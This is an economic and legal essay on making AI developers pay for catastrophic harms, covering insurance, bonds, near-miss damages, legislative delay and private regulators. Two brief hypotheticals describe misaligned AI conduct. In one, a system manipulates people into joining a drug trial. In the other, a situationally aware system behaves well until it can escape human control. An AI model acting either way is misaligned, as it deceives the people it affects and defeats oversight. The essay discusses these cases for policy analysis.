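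The developer may also have spent its cash by the time an accident happens. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but it raised that money to spend, mostly on computing power. Some of it will buy equipment that creditors could sell, but they couldn't sell leased chips, and a trained model may have little resale value if it has just caused a disaster.

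Less is known about OpenAI. It has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside part of its roughly $60 billion of investor funds to pay claims. The insurance would cover only a thousandth of the harm in the running example. Even with all of the investor funds added, the total would have been well below the $150 billion needed to make care worthwhile. These figures are more than a year old, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since.

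### Does a high market value make developers careful?

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion at the price it set in November, more than six times its estimated cash. Most of that value depends on profits that investors expect in the future, and victims could not collect it if a disaster made those profits unlikely. Anthropic itself warned that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Market values can also change quickly without a disaster. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which reduced its market value by roughly $260 billion, more than the company's estimated cash.

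A company may still be able to pay after its market value falls. BP lost about half its value within weeks of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, but it paid more than $60 billion over the following years, partly by selling oilfields and other assets. Its remaining business was still profitable, and people continued to buy oil. An AI developer could pay in the same way if customers kept using its models after an accident, but it would be much less able to pay if governments ordered it to withdraw them.

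Deterrence, however, depends on how much the shareholders lose, which can be far more than the victims collect. Suppose Anthropic caused $300 billion of harm. If its shares kept their value, it could sell new ones to pay the victims, and existing shareholders would lose the $300 billion. If the shares became worthless, the victims might receive very little, but the shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion. Both losses are well over $150 billion, so Anthropic would take care in the running example as long as its managers acted for its shareholders. Considering only its cash would therefore overstate the incentive problem.

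The cap on shareholders' liability matters when the harm exceeds the company's market value. In the Lloyd's scenario, shareholders would bear at most 43% of the harm, and in a disaster as costly as Covid-19, at most 9%. They would therefore want some precautions, but not enough.

Expensive precautions are a particular problem when they involve delay. Reducing the chance of ruin from 5% to 1% protects 4% of the company's value, or $60 billion at a market value of $1.5 trillion. Shareholders would pay $6 billion for testing that achieved this, but they would not accept a delay that let rivals take enough business to reduce the company's value by 5%, or $75 billion. If the possible harm is $3.5 trillion, the same reduction in risk is worth $140 billion to society, so society should prefer the delay even if nobody gained from the company's lost business. A higher valuation would not change the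 shareholders' decision, because it would increase the cost and the benefit of the delay in the same proportion.

The people who run the company may have different interests from its shareholders. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's founders will keep 50.1% of the votes. A founder whose fortune depends on one company has more reason to fear its collapse than an investor who owns shares in many. Managers on short contracts may have less reason to fear it, since they could collect several years of bonuses before a rare disaster occurs.

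A government rescue could also weaken deterrence, because shareholders who expect to keep something after a disaster have less to lose. Trout calls this charity hazard and asks whether the leading AI developers might be too big to fail. A rescue can follow even when the law sets no limit on liability, as happened after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Japanese law made the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, liable for all the damage. The company could not pay, so the government provided money for compensation and took control in 2012. The existing shareholders lost most, but not all, of their investment.

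Shareholders' losses would deter a developer least if its business were already failing. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its costs are fixed, and that the company warned that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default. If a slump in demand reduced Anthropic's market value to $100 billion, its shareholders would be like the judgment-proof developer in the running example. They would gain from skipping $6 billion of precautions, although the system would be just as dangerous as before. If the company had to win back customers or go bankrupt, a rushed release might look like its best chance of survival.

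## Can insurance, bonds or larger damages close the payment gap?

If a developer could not pay for a disaster, the law can require it to pay beforehand, while it still has money. Compulsory insurance does this through premiums.

In the running example, suppose an insurer covers all $300 billion of harm and charges only enough to meet the claims it expects. The premium would be $15 billion for a developer that skips the precautions and $3 billion for one that takes them. However small its assets are, the developer would then expect to lose $5 billion without the precautions and gain $1 billion with them, the same as under full liability.

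Insurance works only if the insurer can see whether the developer takes care. If the insurer can't see this and charges $3 billion, the developer skips the precautions and keeps $7 billion, while the insurer loses $12 billion on average. An insurer that expects this will charge $15 billion, and the developer will withdraw. Society avoids the loss from careless deployment but misses the gain from careful deployment.

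Insurers often deal with this problem by using a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Here the deductible would have to exceed $150 billion, and a developer with that much money would take care without insurance. The insurer could also charge a $3 billion premium, investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the developer had been careless. But a careless developer would then lose only its own assets, so it would take care only if those assets exceeded $120 billion.

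Insurance would still improve the choices of richer developers. In the previous section, the developer with $200 billion deployed a system that earned $8.5 billion because it expected to pay only $2 billion of the $3 billion in expected harm. If it had to insure the $100 billion of damage it could not cover itself, it would pay another $1 billion, so it would expect to lose $0.5 billion and would not deploy the system. The insurer would not need to watch this developer, because it already has enough at stake to take care.

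*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives a smaller example. A person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. When the insurer can observe how careful he is, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected damages if he has no insurance. When the insurer cannot observe his care, insurance usually makes him less careful, partly because paying the premium leaves him with less to lose.

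Shavell also points out that some people cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks. A young AI company might be in this position if it earned its revenue only after launch. The best level of compulsory cover may therefore be less than the full harm.

### Minimum assets and deposits

A government could instead bar companies with too few assets. In the running example, a minimum of $150 billion would admit only developers that take care. Anthropic would have fallen just short of this minimum in June 2026 and probably met it after selling shares in November, although its models would have been no safer.

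An asset requirement keeps some companies out but does not make any company more careful. Shavell shows that the excluded companies include some that society would want to let in. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a system that would earn $20 billion. The developer would skip the precautions, but society would still gain $5 billion. A requirement that excluded the developer would prevent that gain. Shavell finds that the best minimum asset level is always lower than the full harm. A company that can pay for almost all the harm has almost the right incentives, so admitting it does very little damage and may bring a real benefit.

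Shavell's model covers precautions that make an accident less likely. The shutdown mechanism in the previous section is a precaution that makes an accident less severe. Kim and Koh study this second kind in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and find that banning all judgment-proof parties can be the best policy.

A company could also meet the minimum on the day it received its licence and then spend the money. An escrow account prevents this by holding the company's deposit until the danger has passed. With a surety bond, a bank or insurer instead guarantees the payment for a fee and can reclaim from the company whatever it pays out.

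Large deposits are expensive because the company cannot use the money for anything else. Suppose the developer in the running example has to deposit $160 billion for a year and earns two percentage points less on it than it could elsewhere. That costs $3.2 billion, more than the $2.4 billion it would otherwise expect to make from careful deployment, so it does not deploy. The cost would be higher for harms that take several years to appear, because the money would be tied up for longer.

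### What happened in the Texas oilfields

The best evidence on these requirements comes from oil and gas. Companies are supposed to plug their wells when production ends, to stop them leaking methane or contaminating groundwater. Plugging typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. A small company can avoid the cost by going bankrupt when production ends, having paid out its profits before then.

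In 2001 Texas passed a law that made drilling companies buy private insurance for damage they could not afford to pay for. Insurers based premiums on each company's finances and safety record, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses state records to study how large and small companies responded. If small companies had been relying on bankruptcy to escape the costs of damage, the requirement should have affected them most.

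Boomhower found that small companies produced less and their environmental records improved substantially. Larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. The rest was expensive to produce and may have done more harm than good. The requirement therefore seems to have excluded few companies whose output society would miss.

The bonds were small. Their size depends on how many wells a company has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, and the standard amount for 100 or more wells is $250,000. That is at most $2,500 per well, an eighth of the cost of a cheap plugging job. The bonds may have worked mainly because companies with poor records had to pay more for them or could not get them.

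But small bonds leave large clean-up bills when companies do fail. Texas taxpayers are bearing a growing share of the cost of cleaning up abandoned wells, according to the energy analyst Trey Cowan. The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated from 2022 data that bonds for wells on federal land covered only about 6% of the clean-up cost, even at a low estimate of $35,000 per well.

Companies can also sell their old wells to buyers less able to pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue were especially likely to be transferred to companies with low revenue. Transferred wells went on to produce about as much as others, but their owners were less likely to plug them. An AI developer could likewise transfer an ageing model to a company with few assets, so a bond for AI would have to stay in force after a sale.

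The comparison with AI is weakest for the largest disasters. In Texas, production moved to companies that could afford to plug their wells. If small AI developers closed, their customers would move to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and even they could not pay for every catastrophe.

### Sending the bill to someone richer

The law can let victims collect from other companies involved instead of demanding more money from the developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, describes one version in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Suppose one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Under joint and several liability, a victim who wins against all three can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Some American states instead limit each company to its own share, so if one company cannot pay, the victim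 loses the unpaid part of that share.

Joint liability gives a rich developer a reason to check small companies that build on its models. It does not help when the developer itself cannot pay.

A government could then extend liability to those who finance the developer. A lender that had to compensate victims would, much like an insurer, charge more for risky projects and demand precautions, but only those it could observe. Shavell notes, citing the economist Rohan Pitchford, that higher charges also leave the borrower with less to lose, which weakens its reason to take care.

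Shareholders could be liable too. Until the 1930s, if an American national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Under a similar rule for AI, a company like Google that had invested $40 billion in a developer might lose that money and owe another $40 billion. It would have good reason to inspect the developer's safety work, and the expertise to do so. Ordinary shareholders could do little except sell their shares, possibly to buyers with no assets for victims to collect.

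### The nuclear industry's shared fund

Operators of American nuclear power plants carry insurance and are also liable for other companies' accidents. Under the current version of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

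The fund would cover only about 8% of the costs of an accident as expensive as Fukushima. Weil therefore argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the scheme makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. He also thinks that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe.

A shared fund could still encourage precautions if its members supervised one another. Suppose five AI developers agreed to split the $300 billion bill equally. A developer that spent $6 billion on precautions would reduce its own expected payments by only $2.4 billion. But the five developers' combined expected payments would fall by $12 billion, so the other four would want to insist on the precautions.

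Nuclear insurers do this kind of supervision. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

### Would insurers supervise AI developers?

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would like insurers to play a similar role in AI. He argues that although insurance protects companies from the consequences of their mistakes, it can still reduce harm, but only if companies have bad incentives to begin with and insurers have both the means and the motive to improve them.

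Insurers cannot close the payment gap by covering the whole of a large disaster. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover. In the running example, a developer with $100 billion of its own and $20 billion of cover would save $4.8 billion in expected payments and premiums by taking care, which is less than the $6 billion that care costs. Cover of this size would change the behaviour only of developers that have between $130 billion and $150 billion of their own.

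Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main problem in AI. Alphabet and Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion in damages. He worries more about racing between developers, overconfidence and too little spending on safety research. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most insurers will cover, so his conclusion does not extend to larger disasters.

He proposes requiring only the few most advanced developers to insure against specific catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not use a captive, which is an insurer they own, because it would do little to restrain its parent.

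Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. Governments would therefore have to press developers to create a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and threaten to force insurance companies into a joint scheme if they refused.

Premiums alone would give the developer little reason to take care. In the running example, taking care would reduce the expected claims on a $2 billion policy by only $80 million. But if there were just one insurer, it could refuse to cover any developer that did not take the precautions. The developer would comply, because it would still make nearly $4 billion by deploying with care. If several insurers competed, one could drop the condition and charge an extra $80 million.

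Trout's case for a single insurer is therefore strong, but his preference for a mutual is more doubtful. He argues that a mutual could draw on its members' expertise and return savings to them. But those members would have to vote for precautions that cost each of them $6 billion and saved $80 million in claims. They might do so if they feared that one company's disaster would ruin the industry's reputation, as Trout thinks it could.

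An insurer would also need to know which precautions matter. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two scholars of cyber insurance whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could price the risks of individual AI companies. Trout replies that insurers could at least base premiums on a company's size and the uses of its products, which would discourage excessive deployment. But such a premium, like the flat $15 billion charge in the running example, can stop a launch but not make it safer.

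Trout is more optimistic about risks that insurers recognise but cannot measure precisely. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32% of premiums. Insurers did much worse with the September 11 attacks and the Covid-19 lockdowns, which they had not seriously considered.

Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. Most older policies did not mention AI, and brokers told Trout that such policies would probably cover everyday problems such as false statements by a chatbot. Insurers began to add exclusions in 2025, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, prepared optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Some insurers also began to sell separate AI cover. Even before these changes, nearly all policies excluded catastrophes such as war, nuclear harm and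 failures of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's warning to investors about insurers' limited capacity suggests that the payment gap remained in October 2026.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents reveal them. He gives the example of an AI system that has trouble recruiting people for a drug trial and manipulates them into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them, but the system's deceit also suggests that it could have done something much worse. Weil would add punitive damages for that risk.

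Suppose the developer in the running example has $100 billion, so a catastrophe would leave $200 billion unpaid. Suppose also that the same faults cause ten near misses for every catastrophe, and that precautions reduce both by the same proportion. A court should then add $20 billion, a tenth of the unpaid sum, to the damages for each near miss.

| | Without care | With care |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of near misses | 0.5 | 0.1 |
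| Expected punitive damages ($ billion) | 10 | 2 |
| Expected payment for a catastrophe ($ billion) | 5 | 1 |
| Total ($ billion) | 15 | 3 |

The developer's expected payments now equal the full expected harm, although it could never pay for the catastrophe itself. The method works better when near misses are common. Weil writes that punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if near misses happen 1,000 times as often as catastrophes, but may not deter the most extreme risks if near misses happen only ten times as often.

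The charges would also depend heavily on very uncertain probabilities. In his interview with Filan, Weil imagines a near miss that had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, a figure that American agencies use, the first risk would add $1 billion to the bill. With eight billion people alive, the second would add $80 billion. A court that thought extinction ten times less likely would cut the total from $81 billion to $9 billion.

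Weil expects experts on each side to argue over such figures, and accepts that juries will make mistakes. He thinks the incentives will still be right if juries are unbiased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But limited liability undermines this argument. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but juries award $200 billion in one case out of ten and nothing in the rest. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion would pay only $10 billion on average.

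American law is a harder obstacle. Weil acknowledges that courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the victims of a near miss lost $100 million, the $20 billion in the table would be 200 times their loss.

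The Court has made exceptions where someone's conduct could have caused much greater harm. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages. But in 2007 it explained that it had meant potential harm to the person suing, and ruled that juries may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The damages Weil proposes are mainly for harm that other people might have suffered, so American courts would probably reject the largest of them. A fine paid to the government might avoid this rule, but it would need a new law.

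Critics also fear that liability would deter useful products. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball compares American injury lawsuits to a casino and notes that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone masts all developed with some protection from such lawsuits. He would let AI companies and their customers agree in advance who pays for ordinary harms, and protect the companies from lawsuits in return. Ball does not discuss Weil's proposal.

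Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to build it even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. This is convincing if developers collect most of the benefit. But when users gain much more than they pay, near-miss damages could drive a careful developer out of the market, as full liability did in an earlier example, unless the government also subsidised the product.

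Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme and unlikely costs. Weil's proposal partly meets this objection, since managers would have to pay for accidents that happen often enough for them to notice. In Tan's model of an AI race, large enough private liability slows the race, but warning shots alone do not, because the prize for winning stays the same.

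Developers might still learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, a company could train its systems not to deceive people in drug trials without removing whatever made them deceptive. Weil would therefore set higher damages when preventing the small accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. But he recognises that a system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause no near misses, so courts would have no case in which to award damages against its developer.

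## Why can legislatures not pass the terms that theory recommends?

Compulsory insurance, minimum assets and fines for near misses would all need new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo list "legislative difficulties" as a friction but do not define the phrase. It could refer to at least four problems: legislators may fail to agree on a law, they may agree too late, they may be unable to describe in general terms the conduct they want to change, or a later legislature may repeal what they pass. Because of the risk of repeal, developers may doubt that they will face penalties or receive rewards that are years away.

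### Finding enough votes

A simple majority often cannot change the law. In the United States, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House of Representatives and the president's signature. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014) models lawmaking under such requirements when the effects of existing laws drift as conditions change.

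Suppose a law imposes a $5 billion surcharge on developers that skip precautions costing $3 billion. A lenient legislator wants a surcharge of $2 billion, a moderate one $5 billion and a strict one $8 billion. Raising the surcharge requires the lenient legislator's vote, and lowering it requires the strict one's. The technology then becomes more dangerous, the cost of precautions rises to $6 billion, and each legislator wants a surcharge $3 billion higher. The lenient legislator now wants the existing $5 billion, so he blocks any increase. Developers skip the precautions, even though the other two legislators want a surcharge high enough to prevent this.

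A larger change can end the deadlock. If each legislator's preferred surcharge had risen by $5 billion, the lenient one would want $7 billion and would prefer any surcharge between $5 billion and $9 billion to the existing $5 billion. Legislators therefore update the law after big changes but not after smaller ones, even when the smaller ones are enough to make developers careless.

Callander and Krehbiel show that legislators can avoid this by delegating the decision to an agency. Suppose the agency always wants a surcharge $1 billion below the one the moderate legislator wants. It would set $4 billion at first and $7 billion after the change, so developers would take care both times. The lenient legislator would dislike the increase, but when the legislature delegates, nobody knows which way conditions will move. Delegation works even if the agency is no better informed than the legislators,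 because the agency can act without collecting their votes.

Legislatures do pass some AI laws. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). But the bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI, so the total is weak evidence of whether legislators can agree on expensive obligations for the largest developers.

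### Laws that arrive late

Even a popular law takes time to draft, debate and bring into force. Suppose the system in the running example will be in use for four years, with the same risk each year. If a liability law takes effect after three years, the developer pays only for harm in the last year, which is a quarter of its exposure. It expects to make 10 − 3.75 = $6.25 billion without care and 4 − 0.75 = $3.25 billion with it, so it skips the precautions. The law would have to take effect within the first two years to change this decision.

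Legislatures often exempt products already on the market, which can make matters worse by giving developers a strong reason to rush. If the law covered only systems released after it took effect, a developer would make $10 billion by launching the day before, but at most $1 billion by launching the day after.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call government's lag behind industry the "pacing" problem. Ideas about regulation can also move slowly. They first published their proposal for solving the problem in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model. By the time a law journal published the current version in 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.

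In Koh and Sanguanmoo's basic model, only the developer learns. They describe this model as an approximation of the short run, when companies develop technology faster than regulators can respond.

### Why general words fit AI badly

Legislators who have the votes and act in time still have to decide how precise the law should be. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules with standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of that decision to a court after the event. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is the better choice when it will govern many similar cases.

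For example, suppose it costs $50 million to work out a detailed safety rule for AI, and that each case costs $2 million more to decide under a standard than under the rule. The rule is cheaper if it applies to more than 25 cases. With eight cases a year, a rule that lasted ten years would cover 80 cases and be worth writing. If new technology made it obsolete after two years, it would cover only 16, and the standard would be cheaper.

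But developers have to guess what a standard requires. If the developer in the running example expects a court to consider $2 billion of precautions reasonable, it will not spend $6 billion. If that guess is wrong, the developer may find out only after the accident.

Many tools for regulating AI date from a time when most systems did one job, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that these tools carry that period's assumptions about AI. Hadfield and Clark describe a system of the older kind, a formula that uses age, gender and credit score to predict whether someone will repay a loan. The formula has only four parameters, so a lender can see what each one does and change it. A large language model has billions or trillions of parameters and many uses that its designers never considered. A legislature can order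 a lender to take gender out of the formula, but it is much harder to say what a developer should take out of a language model.

Some laws and proposals cover models above a threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used in training, instead of describing dangerous behaviour. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main training run. Thresholds can also cover too many companies, because as the industry advances, a threshold set for today's leading models will eventually include those of small companies that may be unable to comply.

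Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models, partly because developers update their models almost every week. Such a law would also cover a company's internal research and smaller models. It would still have to define a leading company, and it could miss a newcomer that made a sudden advance.

Crude legal categories can lead developers to take too much care or too little. Suppose the law cannot distinguish the system in the running example, which could cause $300 billion of harm, from an otherwise identical one that could cause $30 billion. For the less dangerous system, precautions would cost $6 billion and prevent only $1.2 billion of expected harm, so they are not worthwhile for society. If there is one system of each kind, a tax based on their average harm of $165 billion leads both developers to take precautions, which wastes $4.8 billion on the less dangerous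 system. If there are two less dangerous systems for every dangerous one, the average falls to $120 billion, no developer takes precautions, and society loses $5 billion on each dangerous system.

### Will the law still be there when the bill arrives?

A legislature cannot normally stop its successors from repealing a law. Suppose the developer expects a 20% chance of repeal each year, and that repeal would also cancel liability for systems already released. The law then has a 41% chance of lasting four years. If harm takes four years to appear, the developer expects to pay less than half of the damages and skips the precautions.

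The same doubt applies to promised rewards. A company might spend $6 billion on precautions today in return for a guaranteed $8 billion in three years. But if the promise has only a 51% chance of surviving, the payment is worth about $4.1 billion on average, so the company declines.

A government may also change its mind for good reasons. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and says it will not protect any that are built. People know that once the houses exist, the government will build flood defences, so they build there anyway. Similarly, a developer may doubt that a government would ban a system that hospitals and banks had come to depend on. In the later paper *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo look for limits that a government would still want to enforce when the time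 came.

Laws that are hard to pass are usually hard to repeal, because repeal needs the same votes. Executive orders are easier to issue and revoke. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was rescinded by his successor less than 15 months later. A government that must act quickly may therefore have to choose a measure that developers have less reason to take into account in their plans, because it may not last.

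### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

Legislators who cannot agree on strict rules for large developers may settle for modest rules for the companies that use those developers' models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this compromise can be worse than passing nothing.

Their model has an upstream developer, which makes a general-purpose AI model, and a downstream company, which adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In the simplest version, the upstream developer brings safety to a level a, at a cost of a². The downstream company then raises it to b, at a cost of (b − a)². The product earns revenue of b, because customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share it equally. The developer's payoff is therefore

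b/2 − a²,

and the downstream company's is

b/2 − (b − a)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, because further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50.

Now suppose a law requires the downstream company to sell only products with a safety level of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. Without the law, if the upstream developer did nothing about safety, the downstream company would stop at 0.25. The law forces it to reach 0.40, and it complies because it still makes a small profit. The developer can now gain by doing nothing about safety. It loses some revenue but saves more than that on safety, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.20, and the product becomes less safe than it was before the law.

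Other floors, with revenue still shared equally, give the results below.

| Minimum safety level | Upstream contribution | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40, downstream only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60, downstream only | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 upstream and 1.00 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

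Safety floors below 0.375 change nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, and floors above 0.50 increase it as long as both companies stay in the market.

The two companies might try to limit the damage by sharing revenue differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues examine this for a floor of 0.49, assuming that the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The upstream developer then receives almost 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245 to safety. Its payoff nearly doubles, to 0.370, while the downstream company makes nothing. Safety still falls, but only from 0.50 to 0.49.

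Suitable floors for both companies can make both better off. Each company would like the product to be safer if the other shared the cost, but neither can trust the other to do its part. The law in the last row of the table solves this by binding them both. But the upstream developer would earn more from the downstream floor of 0.60, so it has a reason to lobby for laws that make its customers responsible for safety.

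Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring effect is common within their model. When costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation, there is always a floor just below the unregulated level that reduces safety. But the model includes only one company of each kind, and they leave competition among several companies to future research. They also assume that customers reward safety, that companies always obey the law or leave the market, and that the downstream company never makes the product less safe, although adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards.

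Laufer stresses in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. A legislature could avoid the problem by setting the downstream floor well above current practice, but it would need to know what that practice was and have enough votes for the stricter floor.

### Can legislatures leave the details to someone else?

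*Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) assumes that no law can anticipate every case, so someone needs the power to fill its gaps. Courts usually wait until a victim sues, whereas a regulator can write new requirements and intervene before anyone suffers harm. Pistor and Xu, who apply their theory to financial markets, favour regulators when the law has large gaps, the possible harm is great, and officials can identify dangerous conduct in advance at a reasonable cost. Advanced AI seems to meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that it meets the third, because safety tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave. A regulator that cannot identify dangerous systems may block many harmless ones.

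In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. American legislators therefore cannot count on a vague law to give an agency broad powers over AI, and a more explicit law may be harder to pass.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments have the technical ability to regulate AI in detail, but do not want industry to decide how much risk the public should bear. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulation would affect. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents. Private regulators would compete to achieve these outcomes, and each AI company would have to buy one's services. The government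 would license the private regulators and audit their results.

Private regulators could update their methods without waiting for a new statute, and competition would give them a reason to invest in better ones. Hadfield and Clark suggest, for example, that a regulator of banks could build AI tools that continually sampled a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. The scheme should reduce delay, and legislators would no longer have to describe every dangerous technique. But they would still have to agree on the outcomes, which would involve difficult trade-offs between safety and innovation.

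Outcomes are also a poor guide when disasters are rare. Suppose a lax private regulator supervises five developers, each with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 77% chance that none of them will cause one. Under a strict regulator that reduced each developer's risk to 1%, that chance would be 95%. If no catastrophe occurred under either regulator, a government looking only at results could not tell which one was strict.

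Ball proposes a voluntary version. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect the developer from injury lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, but not from other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection. Legislators might find the scheme easier to accept because developers could decline to take part. But if certification replaces liability, the developer's main financial reason to prevent misuse is to keep its certificate.

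Developers would also have a reason to seek a lenient certifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in the leading proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that judged them. In the running example, a developer saves $6 billion if its certifier does not insist on precautions. Suppose the certifier would lose a licence worth $1 billion if a catastrophe occurred. Leniency raises the chance of a catastrophe by four percentage points, so it costs the certifier $40 million on average. The developer could easily offer enough future business to cover that.

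Hadfield and Clark would have governments audit the private regulators, and Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports evidence that such measures can work, from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

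A government could assign and pay AI certifiers in the same way, but their work would be harder to check. In Gujarat, a second visit could show whether an auditor had misreported the pollution, while two honest experts might disagree about whether an AI system is safe.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it judged a developer too favourably. But insurers could cover only a small part of a $300 billion catastrophe.

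### When slow lawmaking helps

Slow lawmaking can also prevent mistakes, because a legislature that acts early has to guess which precautions will work. Such a guess can quickly go wrong, as it did with the thresholds that missed reasoning models.

Suppose developers will release one system a year for ten years. A proposed precaution costs $6 billion per system and has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it prevents $12 billion of expected harm per system. After a year, everyone will know whether it works. A law that required the precaution immediately and could never be repealed would cost society $12 billion on average. If the legislature waited a year and required the precaution only if it worked, society would gain $21.6 billion on average.

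But the legislature could also require the precaution immediately and repeal the law if the precaution failed. Society would then gain $20.4 billion, almost as much as from waiting. If the chance of success were above 50%, acting early would be better. The case for delay therefore depends largely on how hard the law would be to repeal, and the hurdles that block bad laws also make them hard to repeal.

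Waiting is also risky, because the harm might occur in the meantime and be irreversible. The example also assumes that legislators will learn something during the delay. They may learn more if different governments try different approaches, as American states are already doing.

A legislature can make early mistakes easier to correct by passing a law that expires unless renewed. But a law that expires after three years would not deter a developer whose system might cause harm in the fourth. To deter that developer, the law would have to keep developers liable, even after it expires, for any system they released while it was in force.

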